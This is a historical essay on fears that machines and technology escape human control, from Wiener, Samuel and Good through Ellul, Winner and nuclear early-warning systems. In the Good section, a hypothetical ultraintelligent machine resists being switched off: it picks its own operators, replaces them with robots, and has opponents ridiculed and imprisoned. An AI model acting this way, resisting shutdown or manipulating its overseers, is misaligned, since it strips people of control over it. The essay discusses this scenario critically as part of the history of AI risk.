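Samuel's central claim does not answer Wiener's four steps, because none of them depends on a machine having a will, and Wiener had himself denied in the early 1950s that machines had one. But Wiener had invited the reply by mentioning Butler and the slave, and it is a fair reply to those passages. Nothing in the checkers program suggests that a machine that outplays its master will come to rule him. Samuel ended by offering a choice between magic and the illusion of human will, but many philosophers take a third position, that people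 have a will and that it works by physical causes. Turing had asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed that a teacher had planted.

Twenty years later Samuel had not changed his mind. In his 1981 comments on Wiener, he referred to Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and thought events had shown Wiener's fears to be largely unjustified. In wording he left out of the final text, he complained that people who shared Wiener's outlook were blaming the computer "for man's failings". He told the editor who had requested the comments that he found it hard to write a satisfactory review while disagreeing with Wiener so much. Yet in the same drafts he confidently expected computers to enter many fields Wiener had thought closed to them, and suspected that Wiener would have been even more worried if he had known.

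### Wiener's last statements

In the last year of his life, Wiener returned to the checkers program in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), using it to examine an old religious problem. In the Book of Job and Milton's *Paradise Lost*, the Devil plays a kind of game against God for human souls. The Devil is one of God's creatures, so if God is omnipotent, the contest is a sham. Wiener asked whether any creator, "even a limited one", could play a significant game against his own creature. An inventor who builds a game-playing machine is a limited creator of this kind, and Samuel had lost to the checkers program he wrote.

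On this account, a creator can lose to his machine because he is not omniscient. Someone who knows the complete theory of a game cannot be surprised by it, and Wiener thought such games, including noughts and crosses, were not worth playing. An omniscient being would find checkers equally dull, but for people it remains a real contest, and writing the program gives the programmer no special knowledge of how to win. This is probably Wiener's best answer to Lovelace's objection, because it depends only on the programmer's limits and doesn't require the machine to have any creative power.

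The book also defines learning more carefully than the article had. A system turns incoming messages into outgoing ones according to some principle, and it learns if it adjusts that principle to do better by a given criterion. The learning does not produce the criterion. Samuel could have accepted all of this. He and Wiener disagreed about how likely people are to choose the criterion well.

By 1964 the public had heard a good deal about the subject. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* feature, Burck (1964) reminded readers how long people had feared that their own devices would destroy them. *U.S. News & World Report* published *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with Wiener, on 24 February 1964, about three weeks before he died. Asked whether machines would become smarter than people, Wiener replied that if people were not smarter than the machines, that was just too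 bad, but it would be "suicide" rather than assassination by the machines.

The dangers Wiener described in the interview were human faults: laziness, cowardice about making decisions, and the worship of gadgets. He guessed that people used computers intelligently in about 10 per cent of cases, and in the rest were trying to buy intelligence they did not have. He said that talk of robots taking over the earth was science fiction, unless people decided to leave everything to "Tin Mike", his name for the machine. He also said that the checkers program had regularly beaten Samuel, its inventor, until Samuel "learned a little more about checkers", so Samuel had caught up, at least for a while.

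Wiener now agreed with Samuel that a machine does what people set it to do, and that people are to blame if the result is bad. But he still thought the result was very likely to be bad, especially in war. He pointed out that nobody was an expert in atomic war, because expertise requires experience. A computer that applied a formal definition of victory could "win the war technically and destroy everything". An automaton may give people what they ask for, but they have to work out for themselves what to ask for.

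Wiener now suggested a remedy other than getting the purpose right. He wanted machines that would work out what would happen if someone pushed the button in many different circumstances, and show when not to push it, instead of machines that decided when to push it. Such a machine gives advice, which people have time to question before they act. That deals with the problem of speed from the fourth step of his argument. It helps less when people have got used to doing whatever the machine recommends, which was the weakness he had just complained of.

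In an accompanying article, the magazine asked Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at Wiener's university, whether anyone could halt the technology. Fano said that trying to halt it would be like trying to stop a river from reaching the sea, and that people should build dams to control the flow. He compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous only in irresponsible hands. Wiener agreed that nobody could abolish the knowledge of how to build computers, and compared it to the fruit that Adam and Eve ate. But he denied that people had to use every machine they knew how to build, and recalled that they had held back new weapons before. Fano's knife comparison fits the bottle factory poorly, because the factory's owner was not irresponsible but acted too late.

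"Suicide" is also a misleading word for what Wiener feared. A person who commits suicide makes the choice himself, but when a government hands its decisions to a machine, or a manufacturer automates a plant, most of the people affected have no part in the choice. Some of those who do choose may be neither lazy nor cowardly, just afraid that a rival will do it first. Wiener had described that kind of trap in his letter to Walter Reuther fifteen years earlier, but in the interview he spoke as though "we" were a single person who could regain his self-control.

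### Good's intelligence explosion

Wiener and Samuel argued about machines that learn within a task that someone has set. In 1959 the British statistician I. J. Good (1916–2009), who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, described a machine whose task was to design machines. lukeprog (2012) quotes the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject. Good wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could put it to work designing an even better one. An "explosion" would then clearly occur, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

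Good developed this idea in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) and called it the intelligence explosion. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

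Others had come near the idea. In 1949 John von Neumann argued that machines which build other machines have a critical level of complexity. A machine below that level can produce only something simpler than itself, but above it the process can become explosive. In 1950 Turing compared a mind to a pile of uranium. In a small pile the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away, but in one above the critical size it grows until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds were below the critical size, since an idea put into them produced on average less than one idea in return. He asked whether a machine could be above it.

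Turing's comparison shows what is missing from Good's argument. Good's definition guarantees that the first ultraintelligent machine can design a better one, but it doesn't specify how much better, or guarantee that the next improvement will be as large. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs one that scores 110. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the next machines score 115 and 117.5, and none ever passes 120. If each improvement is 1.2 times as large as the one before, they score 122 and then about 136, and the growth has no limit. The same arithmetic applies to the office rules that bring in more rules. Good assumed, without giving evidence, that each improvement would be at least as large as the one before.

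The checkers program shows the ratio falling below 1. It improved quickly and then, Samuel reports in his epilogue, approached a plateau, because practice could improve the weights but could not supply ideas missing from his list of features. The program is weak evidence against Good, however, because it could not rewrite itself or add to the list, and a machine better than any engineer at designing machines could by definition do both.

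In 1970, Good also asked what would become of the off switch, which Turing had mentioned in his radio talks but not pursued. Good answered that an ultraintelligent machine would give advice, and people would take it because it was sound. The machine could recommend who should be appointed to operate it and suggest that they be well paid. It could choose older men who were not worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed and eventually imprisoned. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines as carefully as they watch that of politicians.

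Samuel would have asked why a machine should mind being switched off, since nobody had given it such a wish. His own account of subsidiary intentions suggests an answer. A machine that works out for itself what its programmer's goal requires may well work out that it cannot reach the goal while it is switched off, and it needs no will of its own to do so. The checkers program could never have drawn this conclusion, because it could represent only pieces and make only moves on a board. Good's machine can understand its own situation, and people act on its recommendations. In Good's story, every step before the robots and the prisons requires only that those people keep taking advice that has served them well.

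## Technology as a force with its own direction, 1954–1990

In Good's story, people lose control by taking advice from a machine cleverer than they are. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) had argued in 1954 that modern societies were losing control in a similar way without such a machine. He thought that people in one field after another adopted whichever method was most efficient, and that each decision was sensible but nobody had chosen where the decisions were leading.

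### Efficiency in place of choice

Ellul taught history and sociology at the University of Bordeaux and had been a leader in the French Resistance. His argument appeared in English as *The Technological Society* (1964). The book is about "technique", his term for all the methods, in every field of activity, that people have arrived at rationally and that are the most efficient of their time. Critics complained that this was too broad. Winner replied in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that English speakers now use the word "technology" just as broadly, for tools, skills, organisations and much else.

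A machine is only one kind of technique in this sense. Ellul gave whole chapters to the economy and the state, and another to "human techniques" such as teaching, vocational guidance, propaganda and sport. A tax office that finds a faster way to sort returns has improved its technique, just as a factory does when it buys a better lathe. Weber had argued that a minister could not judge what his officials told him. Ellul thought that politicians were losing real choice, because a minister whose experts have calculated the best solution can do little but sign it.

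Ellul gave modern technique six features:

- Automatism of choice. Once someone has measured which method works best, nothing remains to decide. Ellul called the person in this position a device for recording results, and said a machine could do the job.
- Self-augmentation. Techniques multiply through many small improvements, by people who could easily replace one another. One technique also makes others possible, as the internal combustion engine did for the car and the submarine.
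- Monism. All techniques share the same character and belong to one whole, so a society cannot keep the good uses and refuse the bad ones.
- Linking. Each technique calls for others. Cars need roads, fuel and repair shops, and these need surveyors, traffic police and planning offices.
- Universalism. Technique spreads to every country and every part of life.
- Autonomy. People stop judging technique by moral or political standards and adjust the standards to fit it.

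Ellul held that techniques increase geometrically. If every ten techniques in use prompt one new one each year, 100 become 110 and then 121, and the number doubles in a little over seven years. He did not deny that people make choices, such as which research a government funds, or that any single technique may run into obstacles. But Matlack (2014) explains in *Confronting the Technological Society* that Ellul thought technology as a whole had outgrown human control, even if people could govern individual technologies. Ellul followed the sociologist Émile Durkheim in treating society as a reality distinct from its members. For example, a country's suicide rate can stay steady from year to year although every suicide has its own reasons.

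Ellul argued in his last chapter that nobody can steer technique from outside, because every attempt to steer it is another technique. Some engineers proposed new machines to help people cope with the existing ones, which would only add more machines. Others wanted to give society a goal again. Ellul replied that technology's original goals, clear a century and a half earlier, had faded from view, and that humanist talk of new ones was a pious hope. Technicians given the task would calculate the goal from measurements of human needs and leave out whatever they could not express in numbers. He called it "vanity" to pretend that anyone could check or guide the process. He asked his American readers to remember, though, that things would go as he described only if people did not pull themselves together and assert themselves.

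Automatism is the weakest of the six features. Measuring efficiency means comparing a result people want with a resource they use, and someone has to choose which result and which resource. An oven that cooks 200 meals an hour is better than one that cooks 150 if the kitchen is short of time, but the slower oven is better if it uses half the fuel and fuel is expensive. Ellul could reply that people usually count what is easiest to count, as the employment office Peter Blau studied did at first, but the office later changed its measure.

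Ellul's evidence for self-augmentation is better. Inventors often reach the same result independently. The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber, whom Winner cites, concluded that the telephone would have arrived at about the same date without Alexander Graham Bell, because Elisha Gray was working on it too. This shows that a society can do without any particular inventor, but not that it must adopt what its inventors offer. Hero of Alexandria, for example, built a simple steam engine in antiquity, but it never became more than a toy.

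### Machines made of people

Lewis Mumford (1895–1990), an American historian of cities and technology, thought the first complex machines were made up of people. *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (Mumford, 1964) dates them to the fourth millennium BC, when kings in the Near East combined writing, astronomy and irrigation with forced labour. The kings organised thousands of people into work armies, military armies and bureaucracies, whose members were specialised, standardised and replaceable. Mumford called this authoritarian technics and contrasted it with democratic technics, the small-scale methods of farmers and craftsmen who direct their own work.

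In *The Myth of the Machine*, published in two volumes in 1967 and 1970, Mumford used the word "megamachine" for a mass of people organised to work as a single machine. He estimated that the 100,000 men who built the Great Pyramid supplied 10,000 horsepower, or a tenth of a horsepower each. Archaeologists now usually put the workforce at 20,000 to 30,000, which would lower the total to 2,000 to 3,000 horsepower. This hardly affects his claim that people learned to build machines out of one another long before they had engines.

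The ancient megamachine fell apart if a message failed to arrive, and its human parts sometimes disobeyed. Mumford thought automation had cured the disobedience, because electronic parts have no purposes of their own. Computers were spreading when he wrote. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. On Mumford's argument, human disobedience is a safeguard, as it was for Blau's inspectors, who made better decisions by ignoring an order. An organisation that replaces such people with machines gets more reliable obedience but loses anyone who might notice that an order is wrong.

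Mumford also claimed that nobody commands the modern megamachine. In his account, authority had passed from the king to "the system itself", and even the technical and managerial elite were trapped in it. He gave no example of managers who tried to change its direction and failed. His example of the pyramids does not support the claim, because the pharaoh controlled that machine. Mumford was more persuasive about why people put up with the system. He argued that it offers everyone food, transport, medicine and entertainment that only a few could once afford, on condition that they ask for nothing it does not provide. He called this a "magnificent bribe". People who accept the bribe come to depend on the system, but their dependence does not show that nobody can direct it.

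Mumford said that he was giving a warning, not a prediction, and that people should cut the system back until they could intervene in it. His example was the astronaut John Glenn, who took over by hand when his capsule's automatic controls malfunctioned in orbit in 1962. Glenn could do this because engineers had given the capsule manual controls, so the episode better supports designing machines that people can override than having fewer machines.

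### Rule by nobody

Hannah Arendt (1906–1975), a German-born political theorist, called bureaucracy rule by nobody in *The Human Condition* (1958) and *On Violence* (1970). Other forms of government differ in whether one person, a few people or many people rule. In a full bureaucracy, each official applies rules that others wrote to a case that others prepared, so a citizen with a grievance can find no one who answers for the result. Arendt stressed that this is still a form of rule and may be a cruel one, and its subjects have no tyrant to argue with or overthrow.

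Weber had observed that whoever takes over the top posts of a bureaucracy can command it. This is compatible with Arendt's account, because officials may reliably carry out orders even when nobody acts on complaints. Arendt was writing about responsibility, and an organisation can leave nobody answerable for its acts even when its leaders get what they want.

Arendt did not think that being part of a large system excused the people inside it. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps, argued at his trial in 1961 that he had been a small cog in a system. Arendt, who reported on the trial, held that a court judges a person and may ask him why he became a cog. Winner found the same defence in the trial of William Calley, an American lieutenant, for the massacre of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai. Calley's lawyers argued that he was too minor a part of the army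 to bear the blame, while his superiors said they had been too far away to know. The courts convicted Eichmann and Calley but no one else for My Lai, so the superiors' excuse seems to have worked better than Calley's.

### Programs that nobody understands

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008), a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), brought the argument back to computers in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Wiener had warned that people might understand a machine's reasoning only after it had acted. Weizenbaum thought the situation was already worse, because nobody could understand some large programs at all, however much time they had.

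Weizenbaum's explanation concerned how large programs are written, not machine learning. Teams of programmers write a large system over several years, patching it to handle errors and new demands, and many of the programmers leave before it is finished. The program ends up applying rules that nobody could state. Weizenbaum concluded that such a system can only grow, because nobody dares to change it much when a change in one part might disable another and nobody would know how to fix it.

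If any two parts of a program can affect each other, 100 parts have 4,950 possible interactions and 1,000 parts have 499,500, so a program with ten times as many parts gives its programmers about a hundred times as much to check. But programmers can choose a design that prevents most parts from affecting one another, and in the 1970s they were starting to do so systematically. They can also test a program whose inner workings they do not understand, or keep an old version to go back to. Weizenbaum described what happens when organisations neglect these precautions, as many did.

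One of his own examples has a different explanation. During the secret American bombing of Cambodia, officers arranged for computers at the Pentagon to convert true reports of air strikes into false ones, which officials believed. When the deception came out in 1973, Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, nevertheless regretted that "we had to become slaves to these damned computers".

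Weizenbaum's colleague Marvin Minsky took a more cheerful view of this ignorance. Winner reports that Minsky, replying to Arthur Samuel, said that someone who sets up a program that evolves may not know what it will do, and so does not deserve full credit or full responsibility for the results. Minsky was thinking of programs that did well, but Winner pointed out that the same reasoning would excuse the programmer of one that did serious harm.

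### Drift

Winner wanted to find out what was true in the claim that technology was out of control. He started from the fact that well-informed people kept making this claim even though it seemed bizarre when taken literally. He thanked Weizenbaum, among others, for comments on his drafts.

Langdon Winner used the term "drift" for the process by which people's separate choices add up to a result that none of them chose. His clearest example came from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sami, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s, herders chose to buy snowmobiles to make herding faster. The snowmobiles did make it faster, but they cost money, and herders who could not keep up had to work for wages or became unemployed, a condition their society had never known. A community of near equals soon had richer and poorer members, which no herder had intended.

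Winner knew that such surprises were ancient. He quoted the Athenian statesman Solon on the danger in all action, and Arendt on how any deed sets off reactions by other people that never quite end. He thought modern societies were unusual in relying on such surprises. People welcome an invention partly because they expect it to have good uses that nobody has yet imagined, and they accept the bad surprises that come with them. In his phrase, the harm is "not not intended", because nobody planned to prevent it. Some of it, such as the growing noise of cities, was easy to foresee and happened anyway.

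Democratic politics handles drift badly, because people organise to defend an interest only when they know it is in danger. By the time they notice the damage, they can usually ask only for compensation. Winner did not expect better forecasting to solve this, because he thought researchers would go on listing the effects of each technology and leave it to "mankind" to decide, without helping anyone to judge what would be wise.

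### Reverse adaptation

Winner used the term "reverse adaptation" for people adjusting their ends to suit the means they have. The idea resembles goal displacement, which Robert Merton had described in officials, but Winner extended it to whole industries and their customers. Merton also saw the connection, writing in his introduction to Ellul's book that technique turns means into ends and that "know-how" takes on an ultimate value (quoted by Mars Hill Audio).

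School tests are a small example. A computer can mark multiple-choice answers cheaply but cannot mark an essay, so the American College Board stopped relying on essays. Nobody had decided that writing was unimportant, but teachers then had less reason to teach it, and officials began to worry that pupils could no longer write.

In large organisations the process is more deliberate, because they need to plan years ahead and the people they are supposed to serve may change their minds. Winner listed five ways such organisations respond: they control their markets, influence the agencies that regulate them, look for a new mission when the old one is complete, stimulate the demand they supply, and announce a threat or shortage that only their own expansion can meet. His example of looking for a new mission was NASA, which after the Moon landings proposed a shuttle, a trip to Mars and colonies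 in space, always arguing that the country should not break up such a capable team.

Winner showed that organisations try to choose their own ends, but not how often they succeed. Opponents with votes and budgets could still defeat them. NASA's share of federal spending fell from over 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent in 1975, and it did not get the trip to Mars it wanted. In 1971, despite heavy lobbying, Congress also cancelled the American supersonic airliner, another project that Winner mentions.

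### Loss of agency in complex systems

Winner's last theme was that people cannot direct what they do not understand. He argued that science had increased ignorance in one sense, because each person now grasps a smaller share of what others know. Most people cannot build, repair or explain the devices their lives depend on, and must trust that somebody else can.

He gave the example of the American bombing of North Vietnam. In 1966 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that worked for the Pentagon, evaluated the bombing and found that it had no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to fight in the South. Intelligence staff had carefully counted the bridges and railway lines that the bombs destroyed, and other staff had followed the war in the South. Nobody had systematically connected the two, so the campaign continued without anyone knowing whether it worked. The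 institute then recommended a barrier of sensors and new weapons, which it expected to need repeated improvement as the enemy adapted.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom had argued that nobody needs to understand the whole. If officials change policy in small steps, and each important interest has an agency to look after it, the agencies will correct one another's mistakes. Winner compared this to Adam Smith's invisible hand and asked what guaranteed a good result. He said modern cities showed that a long series of local improvements can add up to a mess. Both men relied on examples they had picked themselves. Lindblom's method probably works well where damage appears quickly and officials can undo it, and badly where neither is true, as when a city spreads out around motorways and can no longer do without them.

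### What Winner kept of Ellul, and what he dropped

Like Ellul, Winner wrote about organisations as well as hardware. He kept Ellul's claims that people can choose the parts of a development without choosing the whole, and that means reshape ends. He developed the second claim into the idea of reverse adaptation. He also accepted that a society that depends on a technology has to supply everything that technology requires. For example, people who heat and light their homes with electricity need power stations, whatever they think of them.

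Winner dropped Ellul's idea that technique has a life of its own. He noted that Ellul wrote "as if technique had a soul" and, to some extent, meant it. Winner suggested that people speak of autonomous technology, as they speak of souls, when something is too complex for them to explain. He also rejected Ellul's treatment of science and technique as the same thing. He disputed Ellul's picture of knowledge as growing steadily by small additions, since historians of science had found conflict and sudden changes of direction. Finally, he complained that Ellul ignored the difference between laboratory work and the practical use of discoveries.

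A weaker claim remains, and it is easier to defend. In Winner's version, technology escapes control partly because its effects are hard to foresee and partly because people have got used to not directing it. His model was the original novel *Frankenstein*, in which the inventor abandons his creature on the night it comes to life and the creature, neglected, later does harm. On this account, people could regain control by paying attention, and Winner proposed that they disconnect some technologies for a time to learn how much they had come to depend on them.

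### Captives of other people

Winner quoted two critics of his theme at the start of his book and granted that they made a lot of sense. The political theorist George Kateb scoffed at the idea that machines would develop a will and make servants of their makers, and thought it expressed nothing but fear and hatred of machinery. This is a good answer to Ellul when he writes of technique as a living thing, but it does not affect the example of the Skolt herders, which does not depend on snowmobiles having a will.

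Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer who studied the American arms industry, raised a deeper objection. "Men may be captives," he wrote in *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970), "but only of other men." He thought that talk of people being controlled by their weapons was self-defeating, because it distracted them from finding out who made the decisions and how. Admiral Moorer's remark about computers fits Melman's argument well.

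One of Winner's cases dates from 1 August 1914, when Kaiser Wilhelm II told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the German advance in the west. Moltke replied that this was impossible because the railway timetables for two million men had taken a year to prepare. Winner presented this as a case of a machine that its commander could not stop, but he also reported that the historian Barbara Tuchman found evidence that the army could have changed the plan. If so, the obstacle was Moltke, who either did not want to change the plan or had never asked his railway staff whether they could.

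Melman's advice is less useful where no such decision-makers exist. Inequality among the Skolt Sami arose from individual herders' decisions to buy snowmobiles, and no official imposed it.

### Momentum and missile accuracy

The American historian Thomas Hughes took a middle position. In *Networks of Power* (1983), he compared the growth of electricity supply in Berlin, Chicago and London, and found that politics, geography and law had produced very different systems from similar equipment. He argued that a society can easily shape a young system, but that as the system grows, it acquires expensive plant, trained staff, and investors and customers who want it to continue, and begins to shape the society. Hughes called this technological momentum and insisted that it was not autonomy, because enough pressure can still redirect or stop a large system.

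He had developed the idea from the history of the German chemical firm BASF, which built huge high-pressure plants during the First World War to make nitrogen compounds for explosives and fertiliser. After the war, its engineers looked for other uses for their skills and equipment, and eventually began to make petrol from coal. When the price of oil fell, the process became unprofitable. In 1933 the combine that BASF had joined signed a contract in which the Nazi government guaranteed it a price for the petrol. This is a documented case of reverse adaptation with a clear motive. Hughes's account also explains when control gets difficult, which Ellul's does not. But nobody can measure an industry's momentum in advance, so it is easy to see momentum in any system that survived.

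In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance of nuclear missiles. The first American intercontinental missiles typically missed by a mile or more, and those of the 1980s by about 100 metres. MacKenzie tested the idea, which many people supposed to be true, that accuracy had improved because technology naturally improves.

MacKenzie asked who had wanted missiles to become more accurate. Planners rate a warhead's power against a buried missile silo by *Y*^(2/3)/*d*², where *Y* is the explosive yield and *d* the typical miss distance. Halving the miss distance quadruples the result, as does multiplying the yield by eight. The American air force wanted to destroy silos, so it had a strong reason to pay for accuracy. The navy at first designed its submarine missiles mainly to threaten cities, which gave it hardly any reason to do so, and it set lower requirements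 for their guidance. The guidance laboratory at MIT, under Charles Stark Draper, promoted accuracy tirelessly and found customers for it.

MacKenzie compared missile guidance with the navigation systems of airliners, which used the same kind of gyroscopes and accelerometers. Once these could guide an aircraft across an ocean, airlines had no use for more precision, and manufacturers competed on reliability and cost instead. MacKenzie concluded that the trend towards more accurate missiles was a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people paid for better guidance because they expected it and feared that a rival would have it first. This is strong evidence against Ellul's automatism, since organisations adopted the more accurate device only where they had made accuracy the aim.

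### Winner on studies of social origins

Winner had already answered this kind of study in 1977. He accepted that corporations, agencies and laws influence the course of technology, but asked what technical demands those institutions feel obliged to meet. He thought that whether a society uses a technology at all usually matters far more than how it does so. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he added that technical objects would not matter at all if social origins explained everything, and that an object's design can settle a dispute for generations.

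Winner's best-known example is the low bridges over the parkways on Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. According to a biographer of the builder, Robert Moses, he kept them low to stop twelve-foot buses from bringing poor and Black New Yorkers to his beach. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later objected that the law already barred buses from the parkways. Another of Winner's examples is Cyrus McCormick's reaper factory in Chicago, which bought moulding machines for about $500,000 in the 1880s. They made worse castings at a higher cost, and the factory gave them up after three years. By then unskilled workers had replaced the skilled men who ran the union, and the union no longer existed.

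Both stories fit Melman's account better than Ellul's, because in each a powerful man used equipment against other people. McCormick deliberately chose the less efficient method, which Ellul's theory does not allow for.

The mechanical tomato harvester supports Winner's argument better, since he found no evidence of a plot. Researchers at the University of California developed it from the late 1940s, along with tomatoes tough enough to survive it. The machine saved five to seven dollars a ton but cost more than $50,000, so at six dollars a ton a grower had to harvest over 8,000 tons to recover the price. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the end of the 1970s. Winner argued that years of research in the service of large farms had made this result likely without anyone intending it.

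Politics also played a part. Growers bought harvesters in large numbers only after 1964, when the American government ended a scheme that had supplied them with cheap Mexican labour. A different labour policy, or a smaller machine that neighbours could share, might have left more of the 4,000 growers in business. But small growers had no say in either, and once the machine reached the fields they could only buy it or give up.

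Winner returned to the subject in 1993, complaining that sociologists of technology looked closely at who had shaped an invention but paid little attention to its effects on everyone else. The complaint is only partly fair to MacKenzie, who wrote about missile accuracy because he thought it made nuclear war more likely. But tracing a trend to an institution leaves open whether that institution could have acted differently alone. For example, an American general who gave up on better guidance in 1975 would have had to reckon with continued Soviet improvements.

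## Automatic war and the arms race, 1955–1983

The missiles whose guidance MacKenzie studied also left governments much less time to think. According to *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (1964), by Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, an American B-29 bomber of the 1940s needed 20 hours to carry a bomb to the other hemisphere, while a ballistic missile needed 30 minutes. Wiesner had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and York had been chief scientist at the Pentagon.

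On Hong's figures, a president who sent bombers towards the Soviet Union had two or three hours to recall them before they passed the point of no return, but nobody could recall a missile. The target country had less than 30 minutes to respond, because it first had to detect the attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that the radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning. For missiles fired from submarines off the American coast, the warning was three to seven minutes. Satellites that detected the heat of a launch later raised the warning of an attack from Soviet territory to 25 or 30 minutes, but the short flight of a missile from a nearby submarine still limited the warning of that kind of attack.

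Wiener had such conditions in mind when he warned against machines trained on war games. Others came to have similar fears without assuming that the machines could learn.

### Von Neumann on running out of room

John von Neumann, then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission who had helped to design the atomic bomb, traced the danger to the size of the earth in *Can we survive technology?* (1955). He argued that people had mostly used faster machines to do things on a larger scale, with bigger armies, markets and states, rather than to do the same things in less time, because human reactions and habits set the pace. As long as there was new territory to expand into, this growth absorbed the tensions that new technology caused.

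He wrote that by 1940 even the larger countries of western Europe were too small to fight on their own, and only Russia could suffer a major defeat without collapsing. Since then, aircraft and nuclear weapons had made every country too small. Nations would soon be as unstable in war as Manhattan Island would have been against the weapons of 1900. Even a minor invention might decide a war before the other side could counter it.

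Von Neumann said explicitly that the crisis did not come from accidents or human errors. On his account, countries would be able to destroy one another faster than they could defend themselves even if every machine worked perfectly and every official was competent. He declined to predict whether this would lead to war by 1980.

He also rejected the idea of banning dangerous technologies, because he thought their useful and harmful sides were too closely connected to separate. In a passage quoted in the post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, he saw only one safeguard, "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". This is sensible advice for most technologies, because governments can usually correct their mistakes. It is much less reassuring for nuclear missiles, because one wrong decision might leave nobody alive to correct it.

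### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

One way to deal with the lack of time is to let a computer decide. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, described an extreme version of this idea in *On Thermonuclear War*. Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (1960). Kahn asked readers to imagine a device, costing perhaps 10 billion dollars, that could kill everyone on earth. It would lie thousands of feet underground, with a computer connected to sensors all over the United States. If five nuclear bombs exploded on American territory, the computer would set the device off.

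Apart from the risk of programming errors, this looked like the ideal way to deter a Soviet attack, since any attack would certainly kill the attackers. Kahn nevertheless rejected it for several reasons:

- If deterrence failed, the machine would kill too many people, and nobody could step in to stop it.
- Giving the trigger to human beings would not help enough, because no government would want to spend billions to give a few individuals power over all human life.
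- The Soviet Union would hurry to build its own. Kahn imagined a version of the machine that enforced a whole list of forbidden acts, and pointed out that each side's list would probably begin by forbidding the other to build one.
- Both countries had a great deal to lose and no need to take such a risk.

The scale of a failure can matter more than how unlikely it is. Suppose the machine removed a 2 per cent yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100 million people, but had a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of going off by mistake. It would prevent an average of 2 million deaths a year but cause an average of 3 million, because a mistake, though 20 times less likely than the attack, would kill all 3 billion people alive in 1960.

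Kahn had worried that some colonel would order the machine, and was surprised that everyone he asked rejected it. His real target was a milder arrangement he called a Homicide Pact, in which each side guarantees that a war will destroy both. People had stopped finding this arrangement strange, but he thought it had many of the machine's faults.

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter. It could launch a retaliatory strike if nuclear weapons were exploding and nobody could reach the country's leaders, but a few officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. The Soviet government kept the system secret, so it could hardly deter anyone. It may instead have made Soviet leaders less likely to fire on a doubtful warning, because they could trust their forces to retaliate even if they were killed.

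### *Fail-Safe* and the safeguards

The novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), by the political scientists Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, brought the fear of accidental war to a wide public. An unidentified aircraft appears on American radar, and bombers fly to holding points outside the Soviet Union. The aircraft is an airliner, but a condenser has burned out at headquarters, and the fault sends one squadron on to Moscow. When nobody can stop the squadron, the president has New York bombed to convince the Soviet leader that the attack was a mistake. Burdick and Wheeler wrote in their introduction that accidental war became more likely as defence systems grew more complex, and that "the laws of probability assure us that ultimately it will occur".

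The magazine Time replied that the novel *Fail-Safe* had reversed the principle in its title. Under the real procedure, a bomber that reached its holding point had to turn back unless its crew received a positive order to continue. That order came as a series of coded messages that several levels of command had to authenticate. A breakdown in communications would therefore bring the bombers home. The philosopher Sidney Hook argued at greater length in *The Fail-Safe Fallacy* (1963) that the novel misdescribed the safeguards and exaggerated the risk. The critic Robert Brustein wrote in The New York Review of Books that nobody but Hook had taken the novel's claims seriously. Hook (1964) defended his rebuttal in a letter to the Review, saying that the novel had presented itself as "truth" and had greatly affected its readers.

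Hook was right to attack the argument from probability, because the laws of probability do not determine whether the yearly chance of an accidental war stays constant or falls. If it stays at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one such war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and over longer periods it approaches certainty. But if people halve the yearly chance every ten years, starting from 1 per cent, the chance that one ever happens is only about 18 per cent.

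However, the safeguard that *Time* described applied to bombers, and missiles have no holding point. A government can require a coded order before anyone launches a missile, but this does not help if the person giving the order believes a false warning. The accidents that most resembled the novel were false warnings.

### Four sets of false alarms

On 5 October 1960 a new early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a massive Soviet missile attack with a certainty of 99.9 per cent. The radar was picking up echoes from the rising moon, which its designers had not considered, so the 99.9 per cent figure cannot have allowed for them. Wright (2015) notes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that accounts differ on whether the officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, stayed calm or came close to panic. According to Scripps News' *That One Time The Moon Nearly Sparked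 Nuclear War*, they followed procedure and called Greenland to have the radar checked. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a meeting of the United Nations, which made an attack hard to believe. Scientists fixed the fault within weeks.

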